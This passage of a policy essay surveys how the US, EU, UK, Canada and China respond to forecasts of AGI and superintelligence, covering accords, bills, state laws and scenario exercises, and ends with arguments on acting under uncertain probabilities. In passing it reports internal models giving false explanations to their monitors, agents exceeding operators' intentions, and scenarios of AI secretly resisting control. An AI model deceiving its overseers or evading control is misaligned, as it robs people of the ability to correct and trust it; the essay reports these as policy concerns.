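Banks have a similar arrangement of controls, internal checks and outside auditors, but they also have regulators who can punish them, which the accord lacks. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method, so each company can choose its own. Nothing in the four layers requires a company to publish the results or to stop training if an audit goes badly. A company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it might have to answer to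 investors or consumer protection officials, but that threat is weak and untested.

The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards. The wording on board committees is softer, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have them meet by 31 January. No deadline has passed yet, so it is too early to judge whether the companies have complied.

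Despite its title, the accord is not based on any assumption about when AI will surpass people. Its most specific clause, on models that hack, closely matches what three of the signatories had disclosed over the summer. The alarm after Coxon's post probably made a public signing more attractive, but the text reads mostly as a response to incidents. The accord also includes a line, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), that as the technology develops "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

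A week before the signing, Trump told the United Nations that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His forecast is nearly the standard definition of transformative AI. Sanders also expects enormous effects, but he wants a pause. They disagree about whether people will be able to control the technology and what would happen if China didn't stop, so a better estimate of the effects would not resolve their disagreement.

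On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is to consult companies, religious organisations and others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders was the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He announced the idea on 3 September. On 23 September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538).

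The definition of superintelligence narrowed in those 20 days. Sanders and Casar's first summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* applied the term to AI that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition would have banned AGI, and a strict regulator might have applied it to models already on sale. The version they introduced covers AI that *exceeds* human performance across *most* domains, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

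Even the narrower definition is much broader than Nick Bostrom's, which requires AI to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. A system slightly better than people in 60% of domains wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition, but the bill would make it illegal as a superintelligence. The sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, also doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, which matters to developers because they could face prison.

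The pause would start immediately and wouldn't depend on anyone recognising superintelligence. It would apply to advanced AI. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill's official summary defines this as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the pause would stop companies from developing anything on that scale.

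The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or end it quickly by filling them and issuing weak rules. Afterwards, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing the result.

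Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. This provision may have the most immediate effect, because employees at Anthropic and OpenAI say some of their internal models already give false explanations to the people monitoring them. The department could order companies to disconnect, modify or disable dangerous systems.

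Company decision-makers and others who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit intellectual property and other assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The bill's sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Someone who expects superintelligence in 2070 and thinks it would be disastrous could vote for a permanent ban today. The case for the pause depends more on the date, as does the case for Kokotajlo's proposed cut in research computing, because the pause would delay useful products from its first day. Casar emphasised that the bill targets AI that builds better AI without people, the process that makes short timelines plausible. But MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) shows that Sanders's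 office justified the bill mainly by listing the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The incidents and the prospect of AI building better AI probably both motivated the bill.

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Others objected to a mandatory pause in the United States without an agreement that bound other countries. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek such an agreement, but the American pause would take effect whether or not one was reached. The bill remains in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as unlikely to pass.

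### Kill switches and committees

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have a more modest bill that would require developers to build a "kill switch" into their AI systems so that a person could shut them down. According to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Trump has also said he favours kill switches, which may give the idea a better chance than a ban. The case for a switch rests on existing systems, and forecasts of more powerful AI weaken it, as Coxon's objection implied.

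Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, has been working on a bill that would require developers to test their models with government experts for nuclear and biological dangers. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said he hopes the proposal will gain support. Some members want a single body to sort through the many overlapping proposals. As of September, Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, had not decided whether to pursue the select committee that Lieu and Senator Ruben Gallego wanted. Existing committees may resist losing authority, although Solender's sources thought the select committee had wide support. AP reported that by early December senators still had not decided whether to create a committee of their own.

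The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) argues for a committee of both chambers. Its main reason is the forecast that automated AI research is dangerous and close enough to demand decisive action. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, prefers a commission with members from inside and outside government, like those that followed the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. She would also require independent reviewers inside AI companies immediately.

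A commission would bind nobody, and whether it would report in time depends on how soon advanced AI arrives. The 9/11 Commission published its report 20 months after Congress created it. At that pace, an AI commission created in January 2027 would report in September 2028. That leaves plenty of time if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right to expect AGI around mid-century. If the AI Futures Project is right, AI systems would be better researchers than any human before the commission reported. Baird's reviewers look like a good precaution against that possibility, and they would be useful even if it never happened.

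### State laws that need no arrival date

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and a violation can cost a company up to $1 million.

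The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do so by helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with little human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The state can apply this definition without deciding whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2060. Because the law's definitions may go out of date, a state department must review them every year and recommend changes.

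Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. If AI does automate research, it will do so inside a company first, possibly months before the public sees a product. California's requirement therefore covers the stage that worries people who expect rapid AI progress, without endorsing their predicted dates. The weakness is that the state receives only a summary of the company's own assessment.

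New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to have safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The companies that signed the White House Accord have voluntarily promised to hire auditors a year before the Illinois law requires it.

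These laws fit the second argument in the 2016 White House report, that governments can prepare for distant dangers by dealing with present ones. They would look inadequate in a rapid takeoff, since a $1 million fine would hardly deter a company that expected to build superintelligence within months. But they are in force or soon will be, and they cover most of the companies that could build superintelligence.

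Congress may override state AI laws. The Trahan–Obernolte draft would stop states from regulating how companies develop frontier models, but let them regulate models after release and apply general laws to AI. One of its sponsors, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, argued that fifty different state laws could make the country fall behind China. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and members of Congress still disagree about whether a federal law should override them.

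### Voters and the next Congress

Most Americans want more caution. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI is developing too fast, and people overwhelmingly wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. Support for caution predates last autumn's warnings. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Neither poll shows how many people expect superintelligence. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because of a child's homework, a lost job or a new data centre nearby, and many people who want rules will never vote on the issue.

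Public opinion still gives legislators a reason to act that doesn't depend on any forecast. Possible candidates for president in 2028 hurried to publish AI plans in September. In the first week of December, a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign of at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development. Its model is the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Huge numbers of people supported the freeze, and the House passed a resolution for it in 1983, but the resolution wasn't binding and the Senate rejected a similar one.

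Democrats won control of Congress in November and have promised to regulate AI, but they don't agree on how. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible majorities. Progressive Democrats could join populist Republicans such as Hawley to restrain the companies and slow development, or moderates from both parties could unite around faster adoption and American leadership. The think tank favours the second. Forecasts of superintelligence are more useful to the first coalition, but it would also need Republicans who worry more about jobs, children or the power of technology companies than about superintelligence.

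Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding him would take two thirds of both chambers. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Senate there was an even chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, and Trump's term lasts until January 2029. If forecasts like Kokotajlo's are right, a federal law that comes in time will almost certainly need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

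The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The Pentagon committee's report and the companies' minimum standards are both due on 31 January, and the Super Intelligence Force's 120 days run out on 1 February.

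## Responses outside the United States

American officials who think superintelligence is near can try to regulate the companies building it, because most of the leading ones are American. Officials in Brussels, London or Ottawa who think the same have fewer options. They can set rules for AI sold in their own markets, pay for data centres, prepare for shocks, or ask the US government for access to the best models. China has the closest competitors, but its official plans focus more on using AI than on reaching superintelligence first.

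### The European Union: a forecast and a building programme

Ursula von der Leyen made her remark about human reasoning in May 2025. That spring, the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan also forecast that the next generation of leading models would bring a leap towards AGI "capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks, matching human capabilities", in wording that Negele and colleagues quote. The passage gives no year, and the word "towards" commits the Commission to very little.

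The plan is mainly to build three to five "AI gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each, by 2027 or 2028. The Commission also wants to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, of which only about €7 billion is new public money. Five gigafactories would hold about 500,000 chips, half of what OpenAI alone expected to own by the end of 2025. A government could want all this for ordinary economic reasons, so the building programme doesn't show that Europe is preparing for AGI.

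Negele and colleagues judge Europe's preparedness for AGI by three tests and conclude that it is not prepared. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

- **Strategic awareness:** whether governments can follow what the best AI can do and work out what it means for jobs or defence. The EU's AI Office began with €46 million, less than half the initial funding of Britain's AI Security Institute, and has no mandate for national security. Germany has no comparable institute.
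- **Competitive position and leverage:** whether Europe has anything that others need. It has about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and its models trail the leaders by six to 12 months. Its best assets are its large market and the Dutch company ASML, whose machines the makers of advanced chips depend on.
- **Robust strategy:** whether the plans are large enough, fit together and can change quickly. Several Commission departments share responsibility for AI, and decisions on tax and the EU budget still need every member state to agree.

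They propose that von der Leyen commission an "AGI Preparedness Report," modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Someone with technical credibility and high political standing would write it within about six months. It would examine how Europe could share in the economic gains without becoming dependent, how its institutions could cope with rapid change, and how it could help keep the world stable.

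Negele and colleagues defend commissioning a report as a response to a technology that might arrive in 2030. They admit that the EU had fully implemented only 43 of Draghi's 383 recommendations a year after he made them, but argue that hasty action could be worse. Hundreds of billions of euros spent on data centres might be wasted if AI methods changed, and Europe may get only a few attempts. This is a good argument for a quick study, but a study doesn't remove the need for unanimity. The study would be most useful before governments settle the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, which covers the first five years of the window in which Negele and colleagues think AGI might arrive.

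### Rules that don't depend on a date

The EU's AI Act already binds companies, and regulators can apply it without a forecast of AGI. On 31 July 2026, the Commission announced that 38 more people would join the AI Office to monitor developers, two days before its powers over general-purpose models took effect. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission can demand documents, interview a company's staff, impose fines and cut a company off from the European market. The Commission will watch for dangers including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

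The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar chose almost the same threshold for the pause in their American bill, but the European act lets a company above it continue if it assesses and reduces the risks. Fines for developers of such models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. The maximum fine for a violation of California's law is $1 million.

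Thirty-eight people is a small number to monitor every large developer in the United States and China. If companies automate AI research, the most dangerous models may be ones they have not yet put on the market.

### The meeting at Evian

In June 2026 Europeans learned that they might not get the best models at all, after American authorities, citing national security, forced Anthropic to block access to its latest models, Mythos and Fable. At the time, the EU was negotiating for its cybersecurity agency, Enisa, to use Mythos, which can find unknown weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. Without access to such a model, an agency has to defend against it without knowing which weaknesses it can find.

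Von der Leyen raised the matter on 17 June at a meeting of G7 leaders and technology executives, including Dario Amodei, in Evian, France. According to The Sun Daily's *EU chief says Europe, US need to be ‘strong partners in AI’* (2026), she argued that Europe and America use each other's technology and their financial systems are connected, so both would gain if Europeans could safely use the best models. Commission and Enisa officials were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco the next day.

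Six months earlier, Negele and colleagues had warned that European access was not guaranteed and suggested using access to Europe's market to bargain for it. The episode supports their warning but also shows the limits of that approach. Threatening to exclude Anthropic from Europe gives Europe little leverage when the American government has already ordered the company to stay out. Europe would have to bargain with that government, over something it values more than Anthropic's European sales.

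Von der Leyen did not mention superintelligence in her argument. If a model is very good at hacking, access to it becomes a diplomatic problem even if the model is not superintelligent.

### Five British scenarios and no odds

Two days before the Evian meeting, the British government published *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026), which describes five possible futures for AI, including one in which the United States controls who may use the best systems. The report is for civil servants to test their plans against, and it warns on its first page that it is not a statement of policy. The scenarios vary six uncertainties, including how capable AI becomes, how far people can control it and how many jobs it replaces.

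| Scenario | AI's ability by 2030 | Jobs | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Losses confined to certain roles | Most harms contained |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Considerable losses | Widespread misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most cognitive tasks | Some losses, many new roles | Mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Large share of office workers displaced | Generally safe |
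| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Unemployment above recession levels | Leading system secretly resists control |

In an annex, the Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to "over-fixate" on AGI, because the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society before reaching it. Its glossary nonetheless defines AGI as human-level performance or better across most cognitive tasks. AI meets that definition by 2030 in three of the five scenarios.

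The advice is sensible for a ministry that runs schools or hospitals, which will feel the effects of AI gradually. It is less helpful to officials worried about a takeoff. They do need to watch for a threshold, but the important one is the automation of AI research rather than a general label.

The Government Office for Science assigned no probabilities to the scenarios and put estimating them outside the project's scope. Officials can therefore look for policies that work in every future without first agreeing on a forecast. But a department with a limited budget still has to decide which futures to prepare for. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier and treated highly capable AI as a baseline assumption, in effect assigning some of the probabilities itself.

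Events since June support that choice, at least for software, where the slowest scenario's forecast for 2030 now looks roughly like the present. In that scenario, Slow Burn, AI in 2030 can complete programming tasks that take an experienced person days. The best public models already have a time horizon of 27 hours, which is more than three working days, though they succeed at tasks of that length only about half the time.

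Even in Take-Off, economic growth rises only to the level of the post-war boom. That is close to what economists expect by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, and far below 30% a year. The scenario therefore combines an extreme forecast of AI ability with a fairly conventional forecast of growth, so a treasury using it would not be testing its plans against explosive growth.

### The AI Security Institute

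Britain founded its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models and advise ministers on their dangers. The institute has over a hundred technical experts. One team studies where AI is heading and briefs decision-makers on warning signs. Negele and colleagues regard the institute as a particularly advanced example of what they want Europe to build, and credit its expertise with helping Britain get wide access to American models for testing.

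That access also makes Britain dependent on the goodwill of the companies and their government, so the institute has reason to avoid annoying them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments while "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in a written statement on 7 September that one of the institute's own tests was among the incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). He said that existing security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented all of these incidents. He also reported that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest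 models were well above that trend.

The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one to address AI and biological threats and one to respond when autonomous agents cause harm. Both concern abilities AI already has or is close to having. Narayan made his statement the day before Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic, so the money was not a reaction to Coxon's warning.

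### What ministers and Parliament say about superintelligence

In April 2025 Britain's science minister, Patrick Vallance, told a parliamentary committee that the government's planned AI bill would focus on AGI and superintelligence, which did not yet exist, and leave out anything that existing regulators covered (Hersey, 2025, *UK's AI law to focus on levels of intelligence yet to exist*). Almost a year later there was still no bill. Britain has no law covering AI as a technology and leaves it to the regulators of each field where people use it, according to a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026, *AI regulation in the UK*).

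Members of the House of Lords pressed the government on AI in January 2026. One member's question included a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, that future AI systems "may evade human oversight and control" (House of Lords Library). On 26 January, a peer urged the government to start talking to other countries about controls on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Three days later, a minister rejected a call for an international moratorium on superintelligence, arguing that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a world leader in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026).

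That argument assumes Britain can get the AI. In July, after the US restrictions, a House of Commons committee warned that the country might not have reliable access to technology even from its allies, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

On 3 February the Conservative peer Lord Ranger told the Lords that most experts expect AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Published surveys don't support such a narrow range. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave answers that imply only about a 10% chance that AGI will arrive in those six years.

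Narayan's language changed during the year. In a written answer on 21 January, also on Parallel Parliament, he repeated the cautious response about AGI that Baroness Lloyd had given a month earlier. On 12 October, by then a member of the cabinet, he spoke of the moment "as we cross the threshold into the age of super intelligence". The official transcript, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), prints the term as two words, as the White House does, while LBC, a British radio station, printed it as one. The two spellings sound the same, and he gave neither a definition nor a date, so the phrase is poor evidence that he expects AI to surpass people soon.

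His promises were more concrete than his forecast. He said the government would legislate "wherever necessary" and make AI central to Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that the institute was again testing the latest American models, after Narayan had lobbied Washington to lift its ban on British access. He compared the task to policing the factories of the 1830s, when Parliament's first laws achieved little until it appointed inspectors. Britain has still not passed a law for AI developers that inspectors could enforce.

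In September the British Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban superintelligence and restrict its "precursors". Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the pressure group ControlAI drafted it. Under the bill's test, quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), a system is superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities.

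Defining superintelligence by whether a system could defeat the state avoids arguments about whether AI beats people in 60% of domains or 90%. Under this definition, a narrow hacking program might count as superintelligence if it could disable the police and the army's communications. Because a regulator would have to show that a system could defeat the state before it had done so, the controls on precursors matter more than the ban.

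The bill has little chance of becoming law. Parliament scheduled its second reading for 13 November, but the government did not back it and has also rejected a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Pressure for a broader law is still growing. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a new AI bill, and the Labour MP Darren Jones has asked the United Nations to intervene in the development of superintelligence. Jones argued that governments should step in whether or not the companies' warnings are genuine.

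### Canada: preparing for the worst cases

For the Canadian exercise of March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a research organisation, and Canada's Privy Council Office chose scenarios to expose neglected threats to security, whereas the British scenarios are meant to be useful to every ministry. About 30 people took part in the Canadian exercise, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and company representatives.

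In the mildest of the five scenarios, AI stalls at roughly its current level, and the suggested response is to promote its use and strengthen cyber defences. In the next, AI falls short of AGI but people gradually hand over their decisions to it, so governments have to manage disruption and coordinate regulation. The other three involve superintelligence by 2030. In one, several rivals each control a superintelligence and risk a war fought at machine speed. In another, one actor controls the only superintelligence and becomes a tyrant. In the last, nobody controls it.

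CIGI proposes international cooperation in response to all three. A medium-sized country can protect its hospitals and power stations from hackers, but it can't stop an American or Chinese company from building a superintelligence. CIGI therefore suggests that if the leading powers won't cooperate yet, other governments should lay the foundations for agreements those powers could join later.

The exercise's overarching finding was that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Participants also raised the idea of preventing anyone from developing either until a legitimate process had judged the global risk tolerable, which goes much further than any policy of the EU or the British government. The organisers put superintelligence into three of the five scenarios in advance, so the exercise is not evidence that AGI is near. It is not Canadian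 policy, and the published account does not necessarily reflect the views of the participants or their organisations.

### China: applications first

China's 2017 national plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. More recent policy focuses on getting people to use AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and government. The guidelines set targets of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet those targets without human-level AI. Xi Jinping likewise stressed practical applications, along with self-reliance in chips and software, at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025.

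There is evidence that Chinese leaders think about AGI, but it is ambiguous. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which could describe an ordinary chatbot. The Politburo may have meant either when it called for attention to it in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. In September 2024, a national standards committee gave a clearer sign by publishing a safety framework that listed the danger of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from people. Chinese companies are blunter. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal.

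Scholars draw opposite conclusions from this record. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University argue in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China is seeking AGI by a route Americans tend to overlook, in which AI learns from robots, factories and the daily life of a city instead of mainly from text. Researchers whom Negele and colleagues cite see China's approach as industrial policy aimed at economic benefits. Critics of the race narrative worry that American talk of a race could create one.

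Both sides can cite the same factory robot as support, since a government might spread AI through industry for its own sake or to collect the experience that AGI needs. A decision to gather the country's scarce advanced chips into a single secret project under state control would be better evidence. A government that expected the first superintelligence to be decisive would have a strong reason to do that, even if it left factories short of chips.

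The draft export controls that China's commerce ministry issued on 16 October 2026 suggest that the government regards AI as a strategic asset. They cover 23 technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

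These limits are looser than those Washington imposed in June, which stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models at all. China's companies want foreign customers, and its models are some months behind, so it has less to protect. The difference may therefore be weak evidence of what Beijing expects in the long run.

### International reports without a date

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to a shared scientific assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. It mostly refers to "general-purpose AI" instead of AGI, and it doesn't predict when AGI will arrive. It treats a slowdown, continued progress at the current rate and a sharp acceleration as all plausible through 2030, and says progress could accelerate if AI speeds up AI research.

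Bengio and his colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". If officials act early, they may impose measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for proof, they may act too late. Their report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps governments with very different policies accept its account of the science.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold between editions. Bengio's group published two shorter updates in the autumn of 2025 for this reason.

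The United Nations General Assembly established a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual summary of the evidence that is meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Like Bengio's group, the panel can revise its judgment each year instead of committing to one forecast. But its mandate covers only non-military uses of AI, so governments can't ask it whether the first country to build superintelligence would gain a lasting military advantage.

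## Whether policy should rest on these forecasts

Sarma and colleagues want officials to plan for AGI the way defence ministries plan for wars they think unlikely. The case for preparing now rests on four premises, all of which critics have disputed: AGI could plausibly arrive early, being unprepared would do great harm, preparation takes years, and preparing too late is worse than preparing too soon.

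### Why the median matters less than a threshold

Suppose a country would suffer a loss of 100 if advanced AI arrived before it was ready. Preparing costs 5 and would remove 60 of the loss. If *p* is the probability that the AI arrives during the period the preparation covers, preparing pays when

60 × *p* > 5,

which means when *p* is above about 8%. The most likely year doesn't appear in this calculation. Suppose the period ends in 2035 and two forecasters both have a median of 2055. One is very unsure and gives a 12% chance by 2035, so preparing is worth 7.2 and the country should pay for it. The other is confident about mid-century and gives 3%, so preparing is worth only 1.8. They would both tell a reporter "2055", but they should give the government opposite advice.

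The typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a median date of about 2057 for AGI, but also a 20% chance that it arrives by 2039. A finance minister who hears only the median might set the issue aside, although 20% is well above the probability needed to justify a measure that protects the country until 2039.

The threshold is higher if the country can afford to wait for a warning. Let *q* be the chance that a clear warning comes early enough to prepare. A country that waits gains 60 and spends 5 only if the AI arrives and the warning came in time, so waiting is worth 55*pq*. Preparing immediately is better only if

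*p* > 5 / (60 − 55*q*).

The threshold is still 8% if there is no chance of a timely warning, but it rises to 15% if the chance is even and to 48% if it is 90%. These figures leave out false warnings, which would make waiting less attractive. The American national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would precede AGI. That disagreement could affect a budget more than a ten-year disagreement about the median.

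### Are the probabilities only guesses?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that policymakers should not use probability estimates of human extinction from AI at all. Their paper *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An insurer can point to past car accidents. An astronomer can use physics and the frequency of small asteroid strikes to estimate how often large ones occur. A forecaster with neither past cases nor a tested theory has only personal judgment, and they think this is true of anyone who forecasts extinction by AI.

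The estimates vary as widely as guesses would. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A threshold for action of 8% falls within the experts' range, so their estimates could justify acting or not acting.

A forecaster's track record would do little to show whether they can estimate the probability of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who forecasts perfectly except that they never give a probability below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Exposing this flaw would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. They also argue, on political grounds, that a government owes people a justification for restricting their freedom, and that an expert's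 unexplained hunch does not count as one.

The lack of past cases is a strong argument against restricting people on the basis of a precise extinction risk, but a weaker one against preparing for AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a relevant record, though they complain that many of the milestones are too easy to mean much. A government that declines to pay for a precaution is acting as if the risk were too low to justify the expense, even if it never estimates that risk, and it owes the public a reason for that too. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, a claim that is no easier to support with past cases.

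### How much would preparation achieve?

A large enough loss can outweigh everything else in the calculation. If the loss were a million instead of 100, and preparation still removed 60% of it, preparing would be worthwhile at a probability of one in 120,000. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, calls this kind of reasoning "false precision". It objects that once someone counts all future generations in the loss, no present concern, including human rights, can compete.

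Less extreme assumptions can also lead to drastic conclusions. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a government that discounts the future by 3% a year would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an extinction risk of only about 1%. A finance ministry would do better to start with losses it already plans for, such as a cyberattack on the power grid or a jump in unemployment, and see whether preparation is worth the cost for those alone.

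The figure of 60 is just as questionable. If preparation removed only 10 of the loss, the threshold would be 50%. Leicht, in *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, thinks detailed policies for superintelligence are likely to miss the point. He expects years to pass between the widespread use of AGI and superintelligence, and thinks officials will not know enough to write good rules, or voters care enough to support them, until that period. Until then, he would work on the labour market, wider access to advanced AI, and governments' ability to understand the technology. He acknowledges that most of this does not apply in a very rapid takeoff.

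If preparation takes years, it may also come too late. A four-year programme that begins in January 2027 does nothing about AI that arrives in 2028. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028 should not count that chance as a reason for slow programmes, and should prefer measures that a government can finish in months. Sarma and colleagues concede that, on the shortest timelines, AI would arrive before most of their recommendations could take effect.

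### The cost of too much caution

Hiring people to test AI systems seems like a cheap way to prepare early, since they will be useful whenever AGI arrives. Regulation can have bigger drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues list compliance costs that large companies can afford but start-ups can't, obstacles to open-source models, limits on AI tools that defend against attacks, and research that never happens. A government can't count the inventions it has prevented, so it may ignore that loss.

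*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives two examples of how this could happen. Requiring a licence to train advanced models would burden small businesses and open-source developers. A belief that superintelligence is imminent could push Washington to impose harsher limits on China's access to chips and raise the risk of conflict.

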